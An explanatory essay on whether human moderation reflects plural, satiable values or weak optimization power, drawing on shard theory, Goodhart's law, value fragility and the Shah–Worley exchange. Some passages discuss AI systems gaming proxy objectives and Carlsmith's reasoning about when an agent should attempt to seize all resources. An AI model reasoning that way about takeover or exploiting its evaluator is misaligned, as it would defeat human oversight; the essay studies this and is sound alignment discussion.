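# Why people stop short of extremes: plural values or weak optimization power

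## Two explanations of human moderation and how to tell them apart

Most people do not push any one goal to its limit. They earn a living and then go home, and they eat until they are full. Two competing explanations of this moderation predict the same behavior now, but different behavior if people had far more money, time or intelligence. Much of the debate comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, because researchers there treat humans as their only example of a general intelligence.

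A baker owns one shop, which makes a decent profit. She closes at three and has turned down two chances to open a second branch.

On the optimist reading, she has what she wants. She cares about money, but also about her children, her sleep and the bread. Her desire for money levels off once she has paid the bills, and the intense ambition she felt while fitting out the shop does not carry over to her home life. On this view, people like her are moderate because their values are plural, satiable and context-bound, so they would stay moderate if they became more capable.

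The pessimist reading is that the shopkeeper stops at one shop because a second would be hard work. She would have to borrow, hire a manager she cannot watch, and keep two sets of accounts in her head. If she had cheap capital, tireless staff and forty extra hours a week, she would open a second shop and eventually a tenth. On this reading, people like her are moderate because they are weak optimizers, so their moderation would fade as they became more capable.

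Asking her will not help much, because she would say "It isn't worth it" under either explanation. She could mean that more money has no value to her, or that it isn't worth the trouble of getting it.

### Where the question came from

The current dispute centres on shard theory, an account of human values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry fires, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke. Such episodes produce a contextual value, or shard, which is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a later assessment, quotes Pope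 and Turner's contrast between such heuristics and an intricate set of drives fixed in the genes.

If that is what values are, a person has no single quantity to maximize, and the optimist reading looks natural. According to the programme notes for Pope's appearance on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, future machines might turn out to be ruthless, coherent optimizers, or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires", as people seem to be.

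Others in the same circles doubt that the mishmash lasts. One critic, in the discussion of *Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against*, argued that most people resemble young, unfinished systems, and that highly reflective people work out what their shards are for and pursue that directly, without waiting for a situation to trigger them. Worley (2020), in the discussion of *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, argued that people "bumble a lot", that their actions largely cancel out, and that their ineffectiveness limits the harm their mistakes do.

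Shard theory does not clearly support the optimists, either. *Shard Theory*, an overview from a research-training programme, presents shards as "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents". A utility function here is a consistent ranking of possible worlds. The full ranking is far too large for a brain to hold, so a handful of shards serves as a compressed version. According to the overview, a person whose shards bargained perfectly with one another would come to resemble a maximizer of some blend of them. This leaves open how much of human moderation comes from the values and how much from the compression.

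### Two agents who both stop at ten

Both readings depend on how strong an optimizer a person is. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes ranking the possible outcomes according to the agent's own preferences and finding what share of them are at least as good as the one the agent got. The base-two logarithm of the inverse of that share is the agent's optimization power in bits, so a share of one in a million gives about 20 bits and one in a trillion gives about 40. A reader objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, and another answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. This dispute hardly matters for the baker, because optimization power here means how far an agent can move the world toward outcomes it ranks highly, whether by wits or by money.

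We can't do the count until we know the agent's ranking, and the two explanations differ on that ranking. A small example shows how much the count depends on it.

Suppose agents A and B each decide how many units of a good to acquire, and every unit takes the same effort. When an agent already has x units, the marginal benefit of one more is 12 − x for A and 20/x for B. Each agent stops when the marginal benefit no longer exceeds the effort. If the effort per unit is 2, A stops where 12 − x = 2 and B stops where 20/x = 2, so both stop at 10. Someone with years of records at that effort level would see two equally moderate agents, but the agents would acquire different amounts if the effort per unit fell.

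| Effort cost per unit | A stops at | B stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 11.8 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 11.98 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 12 | never |

Agent A wants no more than 12 units, its satiation point, and a thirteenth would leave it worse off even if it were free. Agent B has only diminishing returns, so each further unit is worth less to it than the last but still worth something. The thousandth unit is worth a hundredth as much to B as the tenth, but B still takes it because by then it costs no more than that. In ordinary speech both agents "have enough" at 10, but only A ever reaches a point where it wants no more.

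Small changes in circumstance would not reveal the difference either. If the cost falls from 2 to 1.9, A moves to 10.1 and B to about 10.5, and the ordinary variation in a person's life would hide a difference that small.

Yudkowsky's count supports the same point. Suppose the possible amounts run from 0 to 1,000 in whole units, and the ranking ignores effort. For A, only the five amounts from 10 to 14 are at least as good as 10, so stopping at 10 comes to about 7.6 bits. For B, 991 of the 1,001 amounts are at least as good, which comes to about 0.01 bits. A therefore counts as a fairly capable optimizer and B as hardly one at all, though both stopped at ten units. Because whether the baker is a weak optimizer depends on what she wanted, one cannot first establish that she is weak and then infer why she stopped at one shop.

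The example also shows that plural values and satiable values explain different things. An agent with ten wants, all of B's kind, and 100 units of time to divide among them spends 10 on each. With 10,000 units, it spends 1,000 on each. No want takes more than a tenth of the total, so the agent stays balanced however capable it becomes, but it never has enough of anything. An optimist who points to the variety of things people care about has explained balance, but also needs satiation to explain why anyone stops.

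### When going further makes things worse

Agent B goes to extremes when optimizing is easy, but this is not a mistake, because by its own standards it gains from every unit. In a darker version of the pessimist reading, more capable people would go further and do worse by what they themselves care about. For that to happen, they must be pursuing a proxy, a simpler quantity that stands in for what they care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives familiar examples, such as measuring test scores when we care about education, or steps when we care about health. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that tracks what people care about tends to stop tracking it once they pursue the measure hard. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in monetary policy in 1975.

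The two curves above will show this if they belong to one person. Let B's curve describe how strongly she wants to see a higher number on her step counter, and A's curve what the steps do for her health. The health benefit of x units of walking is then 12x − x²/2, which peaks at 72 when x is 12. When effort costs 4 per unit she walks 5 units, for a benefit of 47.5. At a cost of 2 she walks 10 and gets 70, very nearly the best she could do. At a cost of 1 she walks 20, and the benefit drops to 40. At 0.2 she walks 100, and it is −3,800. Cheaper effort helped her for a while and then ruined her, and her record up to 10 units held no warning. (This is roughly the pattern that the literature calls extremal Goodhart, in which proxy and true value agree in ordinary cases and separate in extreme ones.)

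For artificial agents, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved something of the same shape. Their agent knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy for its designer's true reward. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must carry if the result is to stay above a threshold of catastrophe. The answer is at least

(1 / p) × D,

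where p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. D is a statistical distance between the safety threshold and, roughly, what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary reward. The 1/p is there because naming one safe outcome is no use if that outcome turns out to be unavailable. The designer has to supply fallback after fallback. With p at one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary-reward baseline of 0.01, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits.

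Below that minimum, the designer has to limit the agent to stay safe. Marklund and his co-authors add a term that keeps the agent's behaviour close to the best that a completely ignorant agent could do, with a parameter that controls how strongly it may depart from that baseline. They show that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some setting of the parameter beat the baseline, however few bits the designer can convey. They call this Goldilocks' law. A poor proxy does some good when optimized weakly but catastrophic harm when optimized strongly.

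The model supports the pessimist's explanation well, but it may not fit people. The proof concerns an agent with a fixed objective over outcomes, and an optimist denies that the baker has one. The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of the next, whereas people seem to generalize from what they have liked before.

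*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that Goodhart effects do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimization does not always hurt. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a proxy score as the true goal plus an error, and strong optimization as keeping only the highest scores. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the top scorers really are good and strong optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, strong optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. People plainly chase proxies, but the pessimist must also show that extreme errors in those proxies are common enough to make strong optimization harmful.

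### Why watching longer does not settle it

No amount of observation can reveal by itself which curve is the baker's. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns wants into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The baker's behaviour is therefore consistent with wanting exactly one shop and planning well, wanting a hundred and planning badly, or even wanting to go bankrupt and planning so badly that she stays in business.

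Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation that fits, fails here. Some of the simplest pairs of wants and planner are absurd, such as a person who wants nothing and has a planner that outputs exactly what she does. Every sensible pair also has a counterpart of about the same complexity with the opposite wants. Watching her in many more situations clears up some milder ambiguities, but not these.

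This limits what the table of costs can prove. It separates A from B only because both agents notice that doing more has become easier and respond sensibly. A baker of type B who never hears about the cheap loan stays at one shop and looks like type A. Inferring anything from her staying there requires an assumption about how she plans, and that assumption must come from outside the record. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They also observe that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share many of them. The cases that follow also rely on such assumptions, and they are more convincing where there is independent evidence that the person saw and understood the opportunity.

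### Five kinds of capability

A cheaper unit of effort is only one way to become more capable, and the others need not have the same effect on moderation.

Means are money, tools, staff and anything else that makes it easier to act. The table shows a change in means, which is the cleanest test of satiation because people's wants stay the same.

Foresight can make people more moderate or less. *Shard Theory* points out that most people avoid heroin although they know how powerfully it would act on the brain's reward circuitry. They can see that a drug habit would crowd out the other things they care about. A baker who foresees that a second shop would take up her evenings refuses it more firmly. But someone who sees clearly what they could do with a fortune in thirty years has a reason to keep earning that a short-sighted person lacks.

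Much satiation is temporary, so a person who is full after dinner is hungry again by breakfast. If agent A wants 12 units a day and no more, it wants 4,380 in a year and 4.38 million in a thousand years. Its daily appetite is constant, so whether it counts as moderate depends on whether one looks at the rate or the total.

Breadth of search, the number of options a person can consider before choosing, strains judgment more than appetite. Suppose someone chooses a flat by its advert, all the flats are equally good, and the adverts' errors are random and normally distributed around zero. On average, the best-looking of three flats will be worse than its advert by about 0.85 standard deviations, and the best-looking of ten thousand by about 3.85. Even a person whose wants can be fully satisfied can end up badly this way, because a wider search favours the options she overrates most.

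Unlike the other abilities, the ability to change oneself can move the satiation point. An agent like A that could edit its own wants might move its satiation point from 12 to 1,000, or to 5, and an agent like B might make itself content. The result depends on which of the agent's present wants control the editing. *Shard Theory* describes a student who turns down the best law school for fear that it would feed an egotistical streak, and interprets this as the student's other values blocking the choice while they still can. Pope said on AXRP that people would happily take a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, but that they want to go on being good people. This suggests people would protect some of their values through a great deal of self-modification, but it doesn't show that contentment is one of them.

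### Other people as a restraint

The baker may also have stopped at one shop because others stopped her. The council may have refused the permit, the bank may have set a limit, or her neighbours may think badly of people who buy up the high street. This third explanation can be mistaken for either of the other two. If agent B is under a legal cap of 10 units, it stays at 10 however much effort each unit takes, and so looks more moderate than A, which creeps up to 11.98.

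Some writers think that restraint of this sort explains most human moderation. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, holds that self-interested people behave well because they conform to formal and informal institutions that settle which behaviour is acceptable, not because societies give them the same innate preferences. In the comments on *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, one reader asked whether human concern for others takes the form it does, and stays stable over a lifetime, only because everyone lives among many others of roughly equal power. If so, a person could lose her moderation if she alone gained power, even though her wants never changed, while an equal gain for everybody might preserve it.

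How much this explains depends on the good. No law or neighbour limits how much tea a person drinks, and people stop anyway. But restraints on wealth and power are everywhere, so nobody has seen many people without them. Restraints are also hard to separate from values. Pope said on AXRP that feedback from other people helps determine which parts of their own planning people endorse and call their values. If the baker has come to value a norm her neighbours taught her, she may keep following it after they are gone, but if she follows it only because she needs their custom, she will stop once she no longer needs it.

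We can therefore use a case to distinguish the optimist and pessimist readings only if we know which capability the person gained and whether other people could still constrain her as she gained it. We can then ask whether moderation persists as that kind of capability increases.

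## A friend made ten times more intelligent

A gain in capability is easiest to picture in someone you already know and trust. In March 2020 Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, raised such a case in the comments on Worley's research agenda. Worley argued in the agenda that people must understand human values before they can align an AI with them. Shah agreed that everyone is confused about values but doubted that the confusion has to be cleared up first. He pointed out that he and his friends are all confused, yet his friends are more or less aligned with him. AI systems that were like his friends but superintelligent sounded "broadly fine" to him.

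Worley thought Shah's friends seemed aligned only because they lacked optimization power. We can easily be wrong about what people of ordinary ability are aiming at, and a much stronger optimizer would pursue those aims far enough for the mistake to matter. This is the darker version of the pessimist reading, and it requires more than a friend going further than before. A friend who used to run one clinic and now cures forty diseases has stopped being moderate, but nobody would complain.

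Shah answered that he relies on more than people's behaviour. He also has a general model of how people work, drawn from evolutionary psychology and from asking what he would do in their place. Worley took this as support for his own view, since nobody can infer alignment from behaviour without such assumptions, and he expected a large gap even with them. But needing assumptions doesn't make them wrong, and shared biology is a decent reason to make these. A better objection is that Shah's model also comes entirely from people of ordinary ability.

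Shah then asked whether the world would be better or worse if a friend became ten times more intelligent, or could stop time at will for everything except themselves and a laptop that still had internet access. He granted that intelligence is not a single quantity but thought the question was still meaningful.

The two gifts differ more than the exchange suggested. The friend who stops time thinks no better per hour, but can think for a year before answering an email, and nobody can object in the meantime. The more intelligent friend can see further ahead and consider more options, but other people can still react. Worley's answer dealt only with intelligence.

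### Bumbling as a buffer

Worley expected the smarter friend to make the world worse, because she would no longer bumble along making good and bad moves that mostly cancel out. Unless she was exactly right about how to do good, she could now do harm more easily.

Suppose a friend takes 100 actions that affect other people. Each action has a 55% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 45% chance of doing 1 unit of harm.

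| The friend's moves | Average result | Chance of net harm | Size of the harm if it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate moves | +10 | 13% | usually under 20 |
| 100 moves that all serve one plan, with a 55% chance that the plan is good | +10 | 45% | 100 |
| The same, with each move ten times as large | +100 | 45% | 1,000 |
| The same, with a 90% chance that the plan is good | +800 | 10% | 1,000 |

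Pursuing separate plans does buffer the friend against doing net harm. When all her moves serve a single plan, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of net harm more than triples even though her judgment is no worse. But if she does more good than harm now, making each move count for more multiplies both, so the world still gains on average.

Worley needed a further reason to get from "riskier" to "worse", and he gave two. One is that some losses may be impossible to recover from, in which case losing 1,000 is worse than gaining 1,000 is good. The other is that the plan itself may get worse the harder she pursues it, because of Goodhart's law.

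### The well-meaning dictators

Worley cited dictators as evidence, arguing that even well-intentioned ones often make things worse because power amplifies their mistakes and misunderstandings. Shah asked for examples and predicted that he would object to them, either because the dictators had not meant well or because they had lacked the power to impose their decisions and had used most of the power they had to stay in office.

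Worley offered Stalin's collectivization of farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan in the seventeenth century, and Hugo Chávez's nationalization of Venezuelan industries. The first two are open to Shah's first objection, because both policies strengthened the ruler's own position, whatever else he wanted from them. Collectivization gave the state control over the peasants and their grain, and closing Japan helped the shogun control foreign trade that might have enriched his rivals.

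Shah asked why nobody had undone the policies. Worley replied that people did eventually undo the first two, and that Chávez's was too recent to judge. He thought such policies had lasted because the leaders kept believing the good outweighed the harm. Sometimes a policy served a narrow purpose that they ranked higher, and sometimes the truth was too hard to find out at the time.

Studies of many more autocrats support his claim about results better than his explanation. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined growth, regimes and leaders in 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Autocrats with good effects on growth turned up no more often than chance would predict, they told readers in a passage that Quartz quotes, while autocrats with bad effects were plentiful. If power only amplified whatever a leader happened to do, it should have produced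 a surplus of unusually good autocrats as well. Something besides amplification must be dragging the results down. (Growth is also a crude measure of how well people live, and it reveals little about what a ruler intended.)

Worley also expected more variance under dictators. Easterly reports in *Benevolent Autocrats* that growth does vary more under autocracy than under democracy, but it varies far more within one leader's term than between leaders. That is odd if the leader's own aims and errors are the cause, since those presumably change less from year to year than from one ruler to the next. Easterly notes that most theories treat autocracy as a system of strategic interactions rather than one person's unconstrained preferences, which is close to Shah's second objection.

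Restraint by other people seems to matter a good deal. Christopher Blattman and his colleagues compared kinds of autocracy across 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. Wherever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, one-person regimes accounted for the difference, according to UChicago Harris, the public-policy school where Blattman teaches. The team found no statistically significant difference in growth between democracies and autocracies with structured parties, legislatures or military constraints. So the danger in a powerful friend may depend less on her abilities than on whether anyone can still refuse her. A ruler whom nobody dares contradict may also hear less of the truth, and so become worse at foreseeing consequences as her power grows.

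Worley himself raised the difficulty that a friend made ten times more intelligent should also be better at thinking through consequences, which the dictators could not do. He replied that the orthogonality thesis makes it unlikely that better foresight would fully offset the extra power. That thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. It implies nothing about how quickly foresight grows compared with power, so it helps Worley only if the friend's goals are already wrong.

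This seems to me the real crux of the dictator example... and it turns on what kind of mistake the powerful person is making.

A woman who uses a step counter because she wants to be healthy will stop at 12 units once she can foresee what 100 would do to her. If she wants the high number for its own sake, foresight only helps her reach a higher one. Similarly, a ruler who foresaw the famine would have dropped collectivization if he wanted well-fed peasants, but not if he wanted the grain. Worley gives ignorance and narrow purpose as the two reasons why bad policies lasted, and foresight would remove only the ignorance.

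### Whether a duller friend would be safer

Shah then asked whether, if it would be bad to make a friend ten times more intelligent, it would be good to make the friend ten times dumber. He wrote that it would be shocking if people were already at the best absolute level of intelligence. He guessed that Worley cared about relative intelligence, and asked what would happen if everyone's intelligence rose or fell together.

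The question has the same form as a test that Bostrom and Ord (2006) designed in *The Reversal Test* to expose status quo bias. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity should consider decreasing it. If that seems bad too, they owe an explanation of why the present amount is about right. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to a hypothetical technology for improving human thinking and concluded that the case for it is very strong when judged by consequences.

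Worley passed the test by accepting that humanity would be safer from itself if it were less intelligent, leaving aside outside threats such as asteroids. Chimpanzees may not lead happy lives, he argued, but one chimp's desire for a lot of bananas could not drive them extinct. He added that being smarter than 95% of the population had not stopped people from building atomic weapons.

Worley's position is consistent, but Shah had asked whether the change would be good, and Worley answered only that it would avoid one kind of danger. People who weren't intelligent enough to build a bomb couldn't make antibiotics either. Modest intelligence also hasn't kept chimpanzees safe. They are endangered, largely because humans, who are more intelligent, hunt them and clear their forests. That example favours Shah's suggestion that relative intelligence matters most.

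Worley also suggested that humanity must still be below the dangerous level of intelligence, because otherwise it would have destroyed itself and nobody would be here to ask. He admitted that he had little evidence about how much more intelligence would be safe. Humanity's survival does not show that the danger was low, because the survivors of a very dangerous history could reason in the same way.

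Shah ended by granting that a well-intentioned superintelligence could make mistakes, though probably not ones that would end civilization. His main complaint was that Worley kept asserting that Goodhart problems are severe without arguing for it, though other writers have argued for it.

### How slightly wrong values could go badly wrong

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shapes it. He imagines minds that have nearly all of those values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single ideal experience forever. Another might want the feeling of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether any of it was real. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future nearly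 worthless, but he doesn't claim this of every value.

These examples are rather unusual. Katja Grace, a researcher who has questioned the argument, compares using them to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Machine-learning systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, a friend whose values differ from yours is more likely to weigh boredom a little differently than to lack it altogether.

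A more general argument comes from extremal Goodhart, the idea that whatever produces an extreme value of a proxy may also destroy what made the proxy useful. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) illustrates this with height and basketball. Height helps, so among ordinary people a taller person is likely to be a better player. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

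Garrabrant also gives a mathematical version. A proxy and a goal follow a joint normal distribution, except that no point can lie beyond a certain distance from the centre, which represents a physical limit. If the correlation is 0.8 and the limit is 5 standard deviations, an option that scores 3 on the proxy averages about 2.4 on the goal. One that scores 4.5 can reach at most 2.2, and one that scores 4.9 at most 1. An option with the highest possible proxy score, 5, scores 0 on the goal, which is the average for all options. Searching harder helps until the search reaches the limit, after which the proxy can rise only if the goal falls.

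Worley's argument requires extremal Goodhart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also describes a milder problem, regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy is the goal plus random error. The option that looks best is then worse than it looks, but it is still the best choice on average. If a friend's values differ from yours only by that kind of error, you should still want her to succeed.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish two ways a relationship that holds in ordinary cases can fail in extreme ones. People may have fitted too simple a model to too narrow a range of cases, or the relationship itself may change beyond some boundary, as the relation between wind speed and height does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. You may have misread a friend because you have only seen her with an ordinary salary. Or you may have read her correctly, but her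 kindness may depend on needing other people, and with enough power she would stop needing them.

### Moral theories at the extremes

People's moral views may behave the same way. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, because they share the route. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

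Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all agree on everyday morality, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. Alexander suggests that a utilitarian who took their view to its limit would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a believer who did the same would have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He doubts that the usual comparison with correlated abilities captures so large a disagreement, because the person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, while each of these futures is an abomination by the other's standards.

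Alexander finds the same split inside himself. His own morality follows all the lines at once, so he feels repelled wherever a single line ends. An optimist would find this encouraging, because someone with plural values has a reason to stay on the shared stretch however fast the train goes, since every extreme offends something she cares about. One reader drew that conclusion. Another replied that staying in the middle is good advice for almost anyone who lacks the power to do otherwise, and at present nobody has that power.

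People who gain power can stay moderate, but power can make it harder to tell which choice is moderate. Alexander observes that utilitarianism works well enough while creating and destroying people is hard. Once it is easy, utilitarians must decide whether a trillion more happy people would be an improvement, and declining to create them is also a decision. A moderate person with that power would face questions that her ordinary habits don't help her answer.

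### Whether the argument condemns most people

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) examines what follows if extremal Goodhart is as severe as the argument for fragility requires. If two agents' values differ even slightly, the best outcome by one agent's values should then be about as worthless by the other's as a random arrangement of matter. This reasoning applies to people as well as machines, because people's values also differ.

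Most people might be "paperclippers" to one another, a term from the stock example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith has friends who would happily endorse some of the futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as endless repetition of a perfect experience. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, often think alike and read the same blogs. Given unlimited power, the first group would aim for bliss and the second for an empty universe. Even the classical utilitarians might split over slightly different ideas of the best pleasure.

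The same reasoning implies that a person should not trust even her own future self with power, since reading a book or falling in love slightly changes her values. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and expects that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. One could avoid the conclusion by claiming that people would agree if they reflected long enough, but he calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

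Anyone who finds extremal Goodhart convincing should worry about Shah's friends, as Worley does, while confidence in the friends is a reason to think that the argument, as it stands, proves too much. Carlsmith points out that if small differences between people turn out not to be disastrous, that would also be a clue about how dangerous such differences are in AI systems.

Carlsmith's imagined person has gained more than intelligence. She has also worked her motives into one consistent ranking of outcomes, taken control of the accessible universe, and rearranged it to suit that ranking. A friend ten times smarter than she was last week has done none of these things. Carlsmith notes that people can live together now partly because checks and balances and other hard limits on power mean they never have to find out what each would do as a superintelligent dictator. A reader of the essay objected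 that if sharing the world with agents of different values were bad in itself, ordinary population growth would be bad too, and it does not seem to be. That objection works for a world in which no one dominates, but it does not address the case of a dictator.

### Values that level off and friends who care

In a later essay on fragility, Carlsmith questioned the usual view that a superintelligence with any wants will push them to the limit simply because it can. An agent may not have a single quantity to maximize, and some of its values may concern its actions rather than their results. It may also care only about the near future, or want things that take few resources. Some differences in values are also harmless. For example, an agent that wants at least one paperclip will be content in a world that a paperclip maximizer has designed.

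Saturation is the most important of these possibilities for the optimist reading. Carlsmith considers an agent that gets 99% of its possible satisfaction from a small amount of resources and needs galaxies for the last 1%. Suppose it could try to seize everything, but would end up with nothing if it failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 99%. An agent that values every unit of resources equally and owns a millionth of the total should try at any chance above one in a million.

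But an agent that still wants the last 1% has diminishing returns without being satiated. It would take the galaxies if it could do so without sacrifice or risk, and Carlsmith grants that an easy enough takeover could tempt an agent even for so small a gain. Only satiation removes the temptation completely. In *An even deeper atheism*, he also warns against assuming that people's selfish wants will saturate and that they will then act mainly on their concern for others. He asks why, if saturation does solve the problem for people, we shouldn't build AI systems whose values saturate too.

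People can act on concern for others before their selfish wants are satisfied. Carlsmith suggests that fragility can fail to hold fairly easily if one agent places some value on how things go by another's standards. The first agent's efforts then also promote the second's values, provided the first understands those values and can satisfy them without using too many resources. This fits Shah's case well, because he was talking about friends, and a friend already cares how your life goes by your own standards. As she grows more capable, helping you takes a smaller share of her resources, so even weak concern could be enough. But any part of her kindness that depended on needing you could fade.

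## The candy lover and the two schoolchildren

Extremal Goodhart is a risk for anything an agent pursues as hard as it can. Turner (2022) argues in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* that people do not pursue their own values that way. In his account, people's values guide their search for plans, but no part of a person searches for whatever would trigger those values most strongly. If he is right, a friend with patchy or slightly wrong values could become powerful without ruining everything.

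### What a liking for candy consists of

Turner uses "value" to mean a contextual value, or shard. Someone who values doing well at school is more likely, in a range of situations, to choose plans that lead to learning, good grades and the respect of her classmates. One such student might care slightly more about grades and practise test-taking tricks, while another might care slightly more about learning and forget a quiz because she is absorbed in a physics book. Both will probably learn a lot and get good grades, so it would be odd to ask which of them has the correct value.

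He works through a liking for candy in more detail. He pictures it as a few thousand small conditional rules, the residue of tens of thousands of rewarding experiences. Three of them might be:

- If candy is in the centre of view, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the current plan could lead to candy, make getting candy a subgoal.
- If someone mentions candy and hunger is above 20, salivate.

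Without the salivation rule, the person would still like candy. Turner thinks the same holds after deleting many of the rules, making some stronger or weaker, or changing the third rule to respond to "sweets" or start at a hunger of 14. But if every rule used the concept of a flower instead of candy, she would eat flowers when hungry. Candy would also play little part in her life if the rules covered few situations, or if those situations seldom came up.

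Each rule takes a situation and pushes her toward some thought or action. It doesn't score states of the world, so there is no quantity to maximize. Turner therefore calls "maximize her candy value" a type error, a programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, like taking the square root of a word. The closest alternative is to find the situation that activates her candy rules most strongly, which would probably be a strange stimulus with no candy in it. He grants that the complaint is a little pedantic, because people who talk about maximizing their values usually mean doing as well as possible by what they care about.

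The rules do produce some moderation. The second stops applying once she has eaten, even if candy is free, so it works like a satiation point. But the first has no hunger condition, and a want tied to a context stays small only while that context is rare. If she became rich enough to own a candy factory, she would see candy all day and the rule would keep applying.

Turner's candy lover might acquire a great deal of candy far into the future, and his main example is an AI that makes enormous numbers of diamonds, so he was not trying to show that people want little, either. His argument therefore answers the darker version of the pessimist reading, in which slightly wrong values end in disaster, but it does not explain why anyone would stop at one shop.

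### Hard work and the mother's verdict

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She has two unrealistic options. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care extremely strongly about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well.

At first the two versions of the boy act alike. The one who cares about his mother's verdict uses a mental model of her to rate every plan, then picks the plan with the highest rating. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans which keep him near the gym score a little higher than they deserve, so he starts hanging around the gym and studying less. His behaviour loses all connection to school when he later works out that scribbling a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees makes his model of her return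 a rating of ten million, while an honest day's work returns eight or nine.

The boy who cares about working hard checks whether each plan has him working hard, and rejects it if it doesn't. The scribbles don't involve him working hard, so they don't appeal to him, however clever he gets. Turner adds that something else may still go wrong with a very capable boy of this kind, because what such an agent values matters a great deal.

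Turner doubts that the mother could fix the problem with the boy who seeks her verdict by improving her standards. An agent that wants only high marks from a judge has a reason to look for the judge's mistakes, and Turner expects the same problem even with goals as simple as petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe. If he is right, the complexity of human values doesn't cause the problem.

Using a judgment to choose what to do is different from making a favorable judgment your goal. Turner might consider five things to do with his brother and choose the one that sounds most fun. He would resemble the verdict-seeking boy only if his one aim in life were to carry out whichever plan he would rate most fun. The woman who wants a high number on her step counter for its own sake does resemble that boy, and anyone who has crammed for an exam and forgotten the subject by the following week resembles him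 to some extent. Most people are probably mixtures of the two boys, and Turner's argument applies to them only to the extent that they resemble the hard worker.

One commenter objected that Turner had only moved the conflict out of the boy's thinking, not removed it. The hard-working boy values hard work as he understands it. If his mother understands it differently, an idea that seems brilliant to him will seem like a loophole to her, even though he never thinks about a judge. Rohin Shah described a boy whose values are nearly right. This boy values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Without trying to fool anyone, he has followed his value past the point where it agreed with what his mother wanted, which is extremal Goodhart from her point of view.

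Turner answered this kind of objection by saying that different values need not lead to conflict. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child is not searching for plans that he would hate. An AI that wants paperclips would choose plans that are terrible for people who want love, but Turner attributes that to the AI taking power and resources from them, not to an error in anyone's judgment. This seems fair for coffee, but the child is harmless mainly because he doesn't want all the coffee in the world. The reply therefore relies on satiation, which the rest of the argument does not.

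Shah thought neither values nor judges need to be perfect, and was unsure which would fail more gracefully. Turner's side has a point in its favour. The mother who relies on verdicts needs her son to care about her verdict, and also needs the verdict to withstand every plan he can think of. With the other boy she only needs to instil the right value, though Shah expected that to be hard too.

### The optimizer's curse

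The gym visits are an example of the optimizer's curse. The same effect makes the best-looking flat out of ten thousand fall further short of its advert than the best-looking flat out of three.

Suppose the real values of a person's possible plans are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and her estimate of each plan's value adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. Suppose also that one plan in a million is a trap, with an estimated value of 100 but a real value of −1,000.

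| Plans she compares | Estimate for the winner, if she meets no trap | What the winner is really worth | Chance that she picks a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 63% |

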